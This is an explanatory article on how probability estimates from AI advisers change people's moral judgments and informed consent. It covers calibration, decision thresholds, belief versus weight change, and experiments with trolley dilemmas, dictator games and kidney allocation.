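# How probability information from AI systems shifts human moral choices and consent

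## Probabilities, moral choice and informed consent: the basic ideas

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems supply a growing share of the probabilities people use to make moral decisions, such as whether to accept a dangerous treatment, which patient should receive a donated organ, or whether to release a defendant before trial. For example, a woman is deciding whether to have a painful hip replaced. She fears that the risk of serious harm is close to 10%. Her surgeon shows her a machine-learning model's estimate of 2%, based on her age, blood tests and medical history, and she agrees to the operation.

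She may have learned a fact from the number and acted on it. Or she may have believed 2% all along, but seeing the figure on the screen made the harm seem more important than her pain. She may also have taken a low number as advice to go ahead. Telling these cases apart takes a few terms and a little arithmetic.

### Risk, ambiguity and calibration

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) lists five meanings of the word. It can mean an unwanted event, the cause of one, the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by the event's severity. The fifth meaning, from decision theory, is uncertainty in which the probability of each outcome is stated or known. (The surgeon who speaks of "a 2% risk" means the probability, as most people do.) Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown or known only roughly.

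In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg used two imaginary urns to show why it matters whether people know a probability. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other also holds 100 red and black balls, but the player does not know the proportion. She wins $100 if she draws the colour she bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg informally asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for both red and black they preferred to bet on the known urn. No set of probabilities fits those choices, because if red is likelier in the known urn, black must be less likely there. People evidently react to whether they have a probability at all, as well as to its size. An AI system may therefore change a choice just by giving a probability where there was none.

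Nearly every real decision contains some ambiguity. *Risk* points out that probabilities are fully known only for idealised dice and coins, and that treating a practical problem as one of risk simplifies it. The patient's 2% is an estimate from other people's records, and the right figure might be 1% or 4%.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 2 in every 100 patients given a 2% risk of a harm will suffer it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish this from discrimination, a model's ability to give higher probabilities to people who will have the event than to those who will not. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. They imagine dividing by 100 every output of a model that estimates the probability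 that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The ranking of the patients stays the same, so the standard discrimination score does too, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would now be given a probability below 1%.

A patient giving consent sees a single risk estimate, not a ranking, so she depends on the model's calibration, which researchers often neglect. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* that heart surgeons quote risk estimates to patients and families during consent, yet most studies of machine-learning models look only at discrimination. Older regression-based scores remain in routine use in heart surgery, and because they were fitted to past operations, they tend to overstate the danger for low-risk patients as surgery improves. A model that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular group. According to the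 review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, patients may consent without fully understanding the danger if the model understates their group's risk, and may turn down operations that would help them if it overstates that risk.

### What informed consent requires

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, after hearing and understanding what matters to the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention in a capable adult's body is normally impermissible without such consent, even if doctors recommend it and it would benefit her.

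The definition contains four conditions. Disclosure is the clinician's responsibility, and the law has three standards for how much to disclose: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her own idea of a good life. Understanding is harder to secure, because many people do not understand statistical information about risks even when it is in plain words. Voluntariness rules out coercion, which most philosophers define roughly as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. Competence is the capacity to make the decision.

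Ben-Moshe, Levinstein and Livengood argue in *Probability and informed consent* that patients should normally be told probabilities such as the 2%, whichever justification for consent one accepts. The usual justification is respect for autonomy, and a patient who knows that an operation can go badly wrong, but not how often, cannot reasonably weigh that possibility against the relief of pain. On a rival account, to consent is to waive a right, and a patient who does not know the odds does not know how much she is giving up. They cite a list of four things to disclose about any risk, namely its nature, its magnitude, its probability and how soon it might materialise. They also think that a number alone is seldom enough, partly because "probability" has rival meanings.

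An AI system can help with disclosure and perhaps with understanding. It cannot help with the other two conditions, competence and voluntariness, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026), which leaves their assessment to the clinician.

### What the number is about

An AI adviser is any AI system, from a risk calculator to a chatbot, whose output a person consults before deciding. The percentages it gives can refer to quite different things.

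A risk score is a model's estimate, as a probability or a category, that a given person will have a given outcome, such as the hip patient's 2%. POTTER, a machine-learning calculator for emergency surgery, also produces risk scores. *Artificial intelligence in modern clinical practice* reports that it is more accurate than an established surgical calculator for emergency abdominal operations. A forecast estimates the chance of an event in the world, such as a matching donor organ becoming available within three months. Stated confidence is an AI system's own indication, in words or numbers, of how likely its answer is to be right. When a chatbot adds "I am 90% sure" to the claim that two drugs are safe together, the 90% is about the answer, since the drugs either interact or do not.

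Calibration applies to all of these, but checking it requires different records: patient outcomes, whether the forecast events happened, or how many answers were correct. One sentence can also combine two of them. In "I am 90% confident that your risk is 2%", the 90% describes how far to trust the 2%, and so concerns ambiguity, but a frightened patient could easily hear it as a 90% chance of a good outcome. Chatbots can also produce a plausible percentage with no validated model behind it. Koliou and colleagues therefore want a prediction model to make the estimate, which a language model may then explain if it passes on the probability and the time span unchanged.

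These numbers are estimates of how likely an outcome is. Turning an estimate into a recommendation also requires judging how much the outcomes matter, and that judgment can vary widely. Surgeons use the ovarian tumour model, which its developers call ADNEX, to estimate the chance of malignancy and choose between extensive and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues work out that this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and so valuing the benefit of the necessary operation at nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. A woman whose estimate is 20% could therefore get opposite advice from two surgeons who trust the same model completely. Whoever designs a display that labels her "high risk" has already chosen a threshold for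 her.

### A threshold for saying yes

The hip patient's choice has a similar structure. Let p be the probability of serious harm, H how bad that harm would be for her, and B how much good the operation would do, with B and H measured on one scale. The expected harm is p × H, and she should accept when

p × H < B

which is the same as accepting whenever p lies below the threshold

p* = B / H.

Suppose that B = 5 and H = 100, so the harm would be twenty times as bad as the relief would be good. Then p* = 5/100, or 5%. At first she believes that the probability of harm is 10%, so the expected harm is 10, which is more than the benefit of 5, and she refuses. When she learns that the probability is 2%, the expected harm falls to 2 and she accepts, although her values have not changed.

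She can use the rule without exact values for B and H. If she knows only that the harm is between 10 and 50 times as bad as the relief is good, her threshold is between 2% and 10%, and the news still changes her refusal to acceptance. A correction changes her choice only if it crosses the threshold. If p* is 5%, a drop from 6% to 4% reverses her answer, but a drop from 40% to 10% does not. An experiment may therefore find that a number had no effect on choices even though it changed beliefs a lot, because those beliefs stayed on the same side of the threshold.

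The rule is a simple relative of one that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which considered, among other things, how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. *The threshold model revisited*, by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), restates the answer. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is now the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and H is the harm to a patient who does not. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%, the one commonly used with ADNEX. A high probability favours treatment here because it is the probability of disease, but it counts against treatment for the hip patient, whose number is the probability of harm.

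Her version also assumes that she gets the benefit whether or not the harm occurs. If the harm would cancel the benefit, the threshold becomes B/(B + H), here about 4.8%, and her decisions stay the same. B can also include moral considerations. If she needs a working hip to keep a promise to care for her husband, the promise adds to B.

### Belief change and weight change

In the worked example, the patient's choice shifted because her estimate of p changed. This is belief change, in which a person chooses differently because she now thinks an outcome is more or less likely. A choice can also shift through weight change, when the person gives a consideration more or less importance, whether or not her beliefs change.

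A second patient has the same values but believed from the start that the risk was 2%, and she was ready to accept. Seeing the figure in print makes her dwell on the harm, and she comes to count it three times as heavily. The expected harm is now 2% of 300, which is 6, so she refuses. Her threshold has dropped from 5% to about 1.7%, although she still estimates the risk at 2%. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such differences with a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harm of treatment against the consequences of the disease. Doubling that term doubles the probability of disease at which she should accept treatment, but doesn't change her actual probability of having the disease.

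Economists also distinguish beliefs from preferences. Cornaglia, Iaria and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Information and Surgery Decisions*, asked people online to imagine being a high-risk patient considering a hip replacement in the UK. A randomly chosen group received forecasts of three outcomes (a long hospital stay, readmission within six months, death within 90 days) in addition to the usual verbal information. The forecasts came from hospital records and stood in for the output of predictive AI. All participants then stated how likely they thought each outcome was before choosing a treatment. The forecasts lowered the share who chose surgery. The researchers' model multiplies these stated beliefs by preference weights and assumes that the forecasts affect choices only through the beliefs, so it cannot show whether the forecasts also changed the weights. The forecasts did not always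 make beliefs more accurate. Participants overestimated the chances of readmission and death, and the forecasts raised their estimates further.

To detect weight change, an experimenter has to rule out belief change. One way is to ask people for their estimates, then show some of them their own figure and show the others nothing. If the two groups choose differently, revised estimates cannot explain the difference.

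Another way is to show a number that is equal for both options. Suppose a transplant committee must choose between a patient who has waited longer and a patient with young children, and the chance of success is 80% for either. That figure gives no reason to favour one patient, and neither would 60% for both. If committees that see 80% choose differently from committees that see 60%, the number has altered how much waiting time or parenthood counts. Both groups need to see equal odds, because a committee shown no figures might assume that the parent would do better, and showing it equal odds would correct that belief. This design can't detect extra weight on the success of the operation, which applies to both patients and cancels out, so it reveals only shifts in the other considerations. Showing people a number that matches their prior belief can reveal both kinds of shift.

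Both methods have gaps that experiments on moral choices must address. A patient who guessed 2% and then sees 2% on a screen may become surer of it, which turns some ambiguity into risk, and Ellsberg's urns suggest that people care about that difference. She may also infer other things, such as that a hospital with so low a figure must be careful. Experimenters can check for these changes by asking about certainty and related beliefs. They must also keep the description of the harm fixed, since someone who learns that "serious harm" means a permanent limp has good reason to revise H.

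Information is normally meant to change beliefs. A patient who wants to decide well wants accurate estimates, and when a calibrated 2% replaces her 10%, she understands her situation better and still decides by her own threshold. Her weights can't be checked against a record in the same way. No count of past operations could show that the harm is twenty times as bad as the relief is good, rather than sixty times. That judgment is largely the patient's to make, and Van Calster and colleagues accept that the weights behind a threshold may vary with her preferences. If a number shifts her weights, her answer changes even though she has learned nothing relevant to it, and whoever chose to present the number that way should explain why.

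A patient may never have seriously considered that she might die. Seeing a figure may lead her to give that risk the attention she thinks it deserved all along, and she would stand by the change if someone pointed it out. Another patient might want to think again if she heard that large red type had tipped her into refusing. Asking whether the person would endorse the shift once she knew its cause seems a sensible check, but it does not settle what the law or a hospital should count as valid consent. *Informed Consent* leaves open how far even mild manipulation, such as putting the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis, invalidates consent.

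## How moral judgments respond to stated probabilities

To measure how a stated probability changes a moral judgment, a researcher has to know what people believed before they saw it. The standard tool in moral psychology is the trolley problem, a set of imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, she has to push a man off a bridge to stop it with his body. The stories say that these things "will" happen, and researchers long assumed that readers treated them as certain.

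### "Will" does not mean 100%

Most readers of trolley dilemmas do not treat the stated outcomes as certain. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people 18 dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. After each choice, participants estimated how likely the stated outcomes were for the five and for the one, both if someone killed the one and if nobody did. Only about 14% of the answers put the rescue of the five at 100%, and 38% put the death of the one at 100%. The average estimate that the rescue would work was 84% in the switch case and 69% in the footbridge case. The lower footbridge estimate is reasonable, since a man's body might well fail to stop a trolley.

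Participants who gave higher probability estimates were more likely to favour the killing. When a participant's estimate that the five would otherwise die was one standard deviation higher, the odds that she favoured the killing were about two and a half times as high. The same difference in her estimate that the killing would save the five was associated with roughly double the odds.

*Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) had already reported the same pattern with two other stories. In one, a truck driver can swerve into a passer-by to avoid knocking a car with five people in it off a cliff. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent person over a cliff. In the first study, of 112 people, 82% judged killing morally better in the car story and 47% in the hostage story. Participants also thought the five were much less likely to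 survive in the hostage story, perhaps because they did not trust the gangster. In a second study, of 401 people, the gap between the two stories was no longer statistically significant after controlling for participants' probability estimates. People may therefore have judged the stories differently partly because they held different beliefs about whether the five would survive.

People might have invented their estimates to justify choices they had already made. To check this, Shou and Song asked one group for the estimates before the choice and gave another group a third option in which nobody died. About nine in ten people in that group took the third option, so they had no killing to justify. The estimates were similar in every group.

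Beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, however. On participants' average estimates for the footbridge case, pushing the man would leave about 3.6 of the six people alive and doing nothing would leave about 2.1, yet only 24% favoured pushing. Because averages can mislead, Shou and Song also did this calculation for each participant. Almost everyone who rejected the killing had given estimates that implied it would save more lives. These people gave weight to something besides the number of survivors, such as a rule against killing.

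Experiments that change the wording give better evidence about cause and effect. In a 2014 experiment that Shou and colleagues describe, Kortenkamp and Moore replaced "will" with "might", and participants rated the sacrifice as less appropriate and less moral. Shou and colleagues instead made the outcomes sound more certain, giving 272 people dilemmas that described them either with "will" or as "100%" certain. With "100%", support for killing rose from 78% to 82% in the switch case, from 71% to 81% in a case about an overloaded lifeboat, and from 36% to 43% in the footbridge case.

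The 100% figure also applied to the outcome of doing nothing, so it is not obvious why it should have favoured killing. The researchers' explanation is that the figure changed readers' beliefs. Readers had doubted that the rescue would work more than they doubted that the one would live if left alone, so certainty strengthened the case for killing more than the case for doing nothing. The researchers also allow that numbers may prompt people to think more analytically and so give more weight to how many lives are saved. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because these participants were not asked for their own estimates. Under either explanation, replacing a verb with a number can change people's judgments. If an AI adviser turns a surgeon's "this will work" into "95%", one patient may become more hopeful and another less, depending on what each had taken "will" to mean.

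### Where a rise in risk takes place

*Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports seven studies in which the final risk of harm affected people's moral judgments more than how much an action changed that risk.

In Study 1, 1,019 people each read one story about a man called Harry. In half of the stories, Harry can certainly save two people, but only by raising the risk of death for a group of four bystanders by 25 percentage points. The four either all live or all die. These stories differed only in the group's starting risk. In the other half, Harry can lower the risk of death for a group of eight by 25 percentage points, but only by killing one bystander. Participants rated whether Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

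| Range in which the risk changes | Raising the risk for four bystanders to save two people | Killing one bystander to lower the risk for eight people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| 25% to 50% | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 75% to 100% | −0.55 | 0.81 |

Expected value cannot explain the middle column. The expected number of extra deaths is the change in probability multiplied by the number of people at risk:

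(final risk − initial risk) × 4 = 0.25 × 4 = 1.

Whatever the starting point, every version loses one expected life and saves two, so anyone who judged by expected lives would rate all four the same. Instead, support fell steadily and turned into opposition when the bystanders' death became certain. The small differences in the last column were not statistically significant.

The kind of disbelief that Shou and Song found does not explain the fall either. The rescue of the two was the same in every version, so doubts about it should have lowered all the ratings equally. Readers who suspected that "100%" really meant 90% would have seen a smaller rise in risk at the top of the scale, so their ratings should have fallen less there. Readers seem to have given the harm more weight as it approached certainty.

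Participants accepted the rise from 0% to 25% most readily, which is not what prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between gambles, would predict. In that theory, people give more weight to changes in probability near 0% and 100% than to changes in the middle, so the rise from 0% to 25% should have looked especially bad.

Study 5 compared moral choices with financial ones and avoided probabilities of 0% and 100%. The researchers asked 809 participants about raising the risk to ten bystanders in order to save five people, either from 5% to 50% or from 50% to 95%. Average support was 0.71 for the lower range and −0.56 for the upper one, so aversion to certain death cannot be the only reason for the gap. In a matching story, Harry could recover a $5,000 investment by raising the risk to a $10,000 one by the same amounts. Here the averages were almost the same, at 0.12 and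 0.05. The researchers conclude that moral harm is special. But the stories differ in who bears the harm as well as in the kind of harm, because the investments are Harry's own and the bystanders are other people. When an action reduced a risk to lives or money, the study again found no effect of where the change fell on the probability scale.

In Study 2, the final level of risk affected support more than the size of the rise did. The study asked 329 people to judge rises to 50% (from 0% or 25%) or to 100% (from 50% or 75%). Support averaged 1.27 when the risk ended at 50% and −1.18 when it ended at 100%. Support did not differ significantly between 25-point and 50-point rises, although the larger rise means twice as many additional expected deaths. The same pattern held among the 71% who correctly recalled both the initial and the final risk.

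Comparing plans side by side, which might have helped people correct this, moved their choices further from expected value. In Study 3a, 395 people judged a single plan and then chose between two. When they saw one plan at a time, they preferred raising a group's risk from 95% to 100% over raising it from 0% to 95%, as expected value recommends. That preference disappeared when they saw the plans side by side. When the choice was between raising one group's risk from 0% to 85% and raising another's from 85% to 100%, they chose the first, which adds 3.4 expected deaths rather than 0.6. Many of these participants would apparently stand by the shift in their weights even if they knew its cause, which is the test suggested in the previous section. Perhaps they thought that nobody should take away a group's last chance.

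People judged reductions in risk much more crudely. In Study 3b, 172 people compared two plans that each killed one bystander. One plan lowered the risk to a group of eight from 100% to 25%, saving an expected six lives, and the other lowered it from 25% to 0%, saving an expected two. Participants had no clear preference between the plans.

In Studies 4a and 4b, which looked for a mechanism, people rated the plan that raised the bystanders' risk from 75% to 100% as more harmful to them than the plan that raised it from 0% to 25%, and this accounted for part of the difference in moral judgment. People also rated some reductions in risk as more beneficial than others, but this effect was less than half as large and did not produce an overall difference in what they thought Harry should do.

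Ryazanov and colleagues doubt that standard moral theories predict any of this. Consequentialism, in its usual form, judges acts by their expected results, so the starting level of risk is irrelevant. Deontology adds duties and rights, such as a right not to be killed, but deontological theories seldom explain why a right should become stronger as the risk nears 100%. The researchers suggest that people may have a stronger claim against having their risk of death raised to 100% than against an equal or larger increase at lower levels of risk.

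A risk display can accurately describe the same act as "this raises their risk by 25 points" or "this raises their risk from 75% to 100%", but the second description is likely to draw more opposition. Ryazanov and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. A car programmed to match ordinary moral judgment would have to estimate both a pedestrian's final risk and how much a swerve adds to it.

### Ratios, gambles and ranges

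In the Harry stories the size of the group stayed fixed while the risk moved. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, changed both together, so that the expected numbers of deaths and rescues stayed constant. They worked with the expected ratio:

expected ratio = (people saved × probability of saving them) / (people killed × probability of killing them).

In the first study, with 110 people, average support was −2.23 for killing 99 to save 100, 0.11 for killing one to save two, and 2.20 for killing one to save 100. The first two plans both save one life on balance, so the net gain cannot explain the difference between them. A plan with a 2% chance of killing one person to save two has the same ratio of lives saved to expected deaths as certainly killing one to save 100, and it received similar support, at 2.04. When the researchers held the ratio at two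 and raised the net gain from one life to 100, support hardly changed.

The hip patient's rule from the previous section has the same form, since she accepts whenever B / (p × H) is above 1. Ryazanov and colleagues think people apply a similar test to sacrificing others but require a ratio well above 1. Philosophers call this threshold deontology, the view that killing is wrong unless the good it does is large enough compared with the harm.

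The two larger studies used a story in which Bob can destroy a stray missile heading for a house, but the explosion endangers people in a field. In one study, with 616 participants, the probability of harming the people in the field made no difference as long as the ratio of expected deaths to lives saved was fixed. Participants were about as willing to run a 1% risk of killing 400 people as to kill four for certain, if either would save five. In the other, with 603 participants, the probability that the missile would kill people did matter. 72% would kill four people to stop a missile that was certain to kill five, but only 27% would do so if it had a 1% chance of killing 500.

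This looks like the reverse of the 2021 result, where probability mattered for harm and not for benefit. The designs differ enough that both results can be right. In the missile story, a lower probability of harm always came with a larger group in danger. If people mind a 1% risk less than a certain death but mind endangering 400 people more than endangering four, the two reactions could cancel out. On the benefit side, a 1% threat means the people in the house will almost certainly survive anyway, and many participants evidently would not kill to remove so small a risk. An accurate forecast that a disaster is unlikely can therefore turn people against a harmful precaution even when the expected number of lives saved is the same.

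In all these experiments, as in the trolley problem, the same judgment can have different causes. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out that a person who approves of the sacrifice may care more about the outcome or less about the rule against killing, and that a person who disapproves may just prefer not to act. A general dislike of acting cannot explain why support fell as the bystanders' risk rose, since Harry had to act in every version. But the ratings do not show whether participants gave more weight to the number of deaths or to the rule against causing them as that risk rose.

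The wording of the question also matters. Ryazanov and colleagues asked how confident people were that someone "should" act, and Shou and Song asked which option was "morally better". According to Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, neither question can show whether people think an act is required or merely allowed. Yeo's own survey presented a choice between a gamble and a sure thing. A ship's captain can attempt a rescue with a 90% chance of saving all 50 people on an island and a 10% chance of saving nobody, or can save 45 for certain, chosen by lottery. For other participants, the gamble had a 10% chance of saving all 50, and the sure option saved five. A parallel story involved dispersing or concentrating a toxic gas.

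In both stories the expected number of survivors is the same for the gamble and the sure option. A morally risk-averse person thinks the captain must take the sure option, a risk-seeking person thinks he must gamble, and a risk-neutral person thinks he may do either. Risk aversion was the least popular view, and Yeo found no sign that the answers depended on whether the probability was 90% or 10%. If that is right, the captain would learn from a precise forecast how many people to expect to save, but it would not change his view of gambling with lives. But about half of the 400 recruits failed an attention check, leaving 201 people across four versions, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

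Real forecasts often give a range of probabilities. Ellsberg's players preferred the urn whose odds they knew, but in moral dilemmas people can prefer a range to an exact figure. In one such dilemma, people rank three options: letting five people die, killing one person with a 20% chance that the five die anyway, and killing one with a 10% to 30% chance that they do. People tend to rank doing nothing last. They also tend to prefer the range to the exact figure when the options mention deaths, but this preference is mostly weak or absent when the options mention survival. A range lets people hope that the true probability is at its better end, and they can use that hope as an excuse when their own interests are at stake.

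### Uncertainty as an excuse

Economists study such excuses with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money she and a stranger get. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let dictators choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the stranger, and $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, dictators still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but a coin toss had decided which option gave the stranger $1 and which gave $5. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% did not. Among those whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the original game, fewer than half chose the equal split.

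When the stranger's payoff is hidden until the dictator clicks to reveal it, she can take the $6 without clicking and tell herself that the stranger may have lost nothing. A precise number would remove this excuse only if she saw it, as she does when the payoffs are on the screen from the start. An AI risk estimate that a manager has to request is therefore a weaker check on selfishness than one that appears before every decision, because the people who most need the excuse may be the least likely to request the estimate.

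*Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010) tested how ambiguity affects selfish choices. Dictators chose between a fairly equal split and an option that paid them more but left a stranger's payment to a lottery. Some knew that the stranger had a 50% chance of winning, while others faced an ambiguous lottery with no stated odds. People usually dislike ambiguity, yet more dictators chose the selfish option when the odds were unknown, and they were more optimistic about what the stranger could expect to receive. The effect weakened when dictators had first revealed how they felt about ambiguous lotteries in a setting where fairness was not at issue.

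In this case, the excuse depends on what people believe. A player in the dictator game who does not know the odds can persuade herself that they are good, but she can't once she is told they are 50%. AI forecasts have the most promise in situations like this. A landlord who puts off a repair because nobody knows whether the boiler is dangerous would find the delay harder to justify after reading that it has a 30% chance of leaking carbon monoxide this winter.

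People can also use a stated probability as an excuse for selfishness. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Exley told participants the exact probabilities in lotteries that paid either themselves or a charity. Participants treated the two kinds of risk very similarly when they compared a lottery for the charity with a certain sum for the charity, and a lottery for themselves with a certain sum for themselves. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they became more averse to risk in the charity's lottery and less averse to risk in their own, which made it easier to keep the money.

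Suppose a donor values an 80% chance of $10 for a charity as much as a certain $7 for it. When the alternative is money for herself, she may value the same lottery at only $4. She has the same information in both cases, but now gives more weight to the 20% chance of failure because doing so suits her. This is a fairly pure case of weight change, and a more precise probability would not prevent it. If an AI model tells donors that a vaccination programme has an 80% chance of success, some will learn how promising it is, but others will use the 20% chance of failure as a reason not to give.

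### Uncertainty as a reason for care

Uncertainty can also make people kinder. In *Uncertainty about the Impact of Social Decisions Increases Prosocial Behaviour*, Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues (2018) distinguish uncertainty about whether a bad outcome will happen from uncertainty about how badly it would affect the other person. Someone with flu who is thinking of going to work may not know whether she will infect a colleague or, if she does, whether the colleague would spend two days in bed or end up in hospital.

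In line with the earlier work on excuses, people behaved more selfishly when they were unsure whether the outcome would happen, but more considerately when they were unsure how much it would hurt someone. This held both in decisions with real money and in hypothetical ones about infectious disease, and making the uncertainty about impact more prominent strengthened the effect. People's views of what others would think appropriate followed the same pattern. People who might seriously harm someone seem to feel obliged to allow for the worst.

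None of these participants received an AI forecast, but the experiments suggest how one would affect people's choices. If the worker with flu has been telling herself that she probably won't infect anyone, an estimate that she has a 60% chance of passing it on removes that excuse. If she has been staying at home in case her colleague is frail, an estimate that the infection has a 0.5% chance of putting him in hospital removes her reason for caution, and she may go in. Going in could be a proper correction, since she may have been imagining a danger twenty times as large. But she might already have believed the danger was small and stayed at home because she did not think she had the right to take that risk with his health. If the figure sends her to work anyway, it has led her to give his safety less weight even though she has learned nothing new about it.

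## How a predicted outcome changes the weight of other moral considerations

People usually see an AI adviser's forecast alongside other morally relevant facts, such as how long a patient has waited for an organ or how poor a defendant is. If the forecast changes only their beliefs about the outcome, they should give those other facts the same weight as before. Experiments published since 2020 suggest that they often do not, although few of these experiments completely rule out belief change as the explanation.

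### Two patients and one kidney

In *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Designers of AI systems sometimes ask the public such questions to find out which values to build in, and the researchers wanted to know whether the answers depend on the information shown. They chose four facts about the patients to match four principles for allocating scarce treatments, taken from the bioethicists Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel.

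| Fact about the patient | Possible values | Matching principle |
|---|---|---|
| Past kidney donation | Donor or not | Reward social usefulness |
| Waiting time | Less than one year to five years | Treat people equally |
| Disease stage | 4 (severe damage) or 5 (failure or near-failure) | Favour the worst-off |
| Predicted chance of being alive five years after the transplant | 72% to 98% | Maximise total benefit |

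Each worker judged 29 pairs of patients. One group saw only the first three facts. The other group also saw the survival chance, but the researchers did not tell them who had predicted it or how.

The workers' preferences changed even when the prediction was the same for both patients, although the researchers had expected it to make no difference. As one would expect, unequal predictions strengthened a preference when they favoured the patient people already tended to choose, and the size of the gap between the two predictions mattered as well as its direction.

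### What a change of weight looks like

A simple model of these choices gives each patient a score, which adds up the facts after multiplying each by a weight:

score = (w₁ × past donor) + (w₂ × years waited) + (w₃ × stage 5) + (w₄ × survival chance)

"Past donor" and "stage 5" each equal 1 if true of the patient and 0 if not. The participant prefers the patient with the higher score.

A participant must choose which of two patients gets a kidney. Neither patient has ever donated. Anna has waited five years and is at stage 4, while Ben has waited one year and is at stage 5. If the participant gives 1 point for each year of waiting and 3 points for stage 5, Anna scores 5 and Ben scores 4, so she chooses Anna. The screen then shows an 85% chance of survival for both. If she gives 0.1 points for each percentage point, both patients gain 8.5 points and Anna still leads by one. Her choice can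 change only if one of the other weights changes. For example, if she gives only half a point for each year of waiting, Anna has 2.5 points and Ben has 3.5 before the 8.5 points for survival are added to each, so she chooses Ben.

Real participants are not perfectly consistent, so researchers often use a version of the model in which a bigger lead makes a choice more likely but not certain. In the most common version, a participant chooses a patient with a one-point lead about 73% of the time. If all her weights halve, the lead falls to half a point and she chooses that patient about 62% of the time. She still thinks that stage 5 is worth three years of waiting, but she answers less consistently, perhaps because she has a fourth row to read. Because a fall in all the weights together may reflect distraction, a change in one weight relative to another is better evidence that her priorities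 have changed.

People may not decide by weighing each fact and adding up the results. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation, which found that people decide in a variety of ways, use rules of thumb and change their minds. Someone who considers only two or three facts about each patient may stop considering waiting time once they see a predicted chance of survival, without having decided that waiting time matters less.

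The comparison group saw no prediction, so equal predictions may also have corrected some workers' beliefs, such as the belief that Ben would die sooner because he is sicker. Showing every worker equal predictions, but with higher odds for some workers than for others, would have ruled that out.

### Predictions from an AI system and from a doctor

In a second experiment, Narayanan and colleagues labeled predictions as coming from either AI or a human doctor. The workers relied more on the predictions labeled as AI. They also gave less weight to the other facts when they saw a prediction, and the drop was larger with the AI label.

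The researchers then compared groups of workers. On their measure of a prediction's influence, AI predictions scored higher than the doctor's by 0.122 among workers under 40 but by only 0.027 among those over 40. The gap was similar for men (0.072) and women (0.080), and larger for conservatives (0.101) than for liberals (0.058). The researchers call this analysis exploratory and warn that the results are not causal. Younger workers may differ from older ones in education or experience with software, for instance, and comparing many subgroups will usually produce some gaps by chance.

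The source effect may partly reflect a change in workers' beliefs about survival. If they thought an AI system predicts survival more accurately than a doctor does, a 90% prediction from AI would have changed their estimates more than the same prediction from a doctor. That would be reasonable if the AI system really was more accurate, but it would not by itself justify caring less about how long someone had waited. Opinions of AI may also have changed since these experiments, which took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

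In an earlier kidney experiment, feedback about participants' own values also had different effects depending on whether it supposedly came from AI or a human expert (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that they cared more about patients' life expectancy than about patients' dependents, or the reverse. Some were told that an AI system had found this, and others that the finding came from a test by "an expert psychologist". With only 60 to 80 people in each group, the result is tentative.

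### Does the prediction already include the other facts?

Workers who paid less attention to the other facts may have had a good reason. A model that predicts survival has presumably already used the patient's disease stage and medical history, so a person who sees the prediction and then marks Ben down for being at stage 5 is counting his disease stage twice. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that workers may have treated an AI prediction as a summary of such facts, though they do not claim to know how people processed it.

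To see how far this defence goes, it helps to divide the weight of a fact into two parts. One part comes from what the fact indicates about survival. The other comes from its moral importance apart from survival. Suppose that a participant gives half a point for each percentage point of survival, and 5 points for helping the sicker patient. Before she sees a prediction, she guesses that a stage 5 patient's survival chance is 6 percentage points lower, which costs him 3 points. The net weight of stage 5 is therefore

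5 − 3 = 2.

When she learns that both patients have an 85% chance of survival, she should drop the 3-point penalty, because the prediction has replaced her guess. She should keep the 5 points, because they never depended on survival. The net weight of stage 5 then rises from 2 to 5, so the summary defence gives her a reason to favour the sicker patient more strongly than before, even though her values haven't changed.

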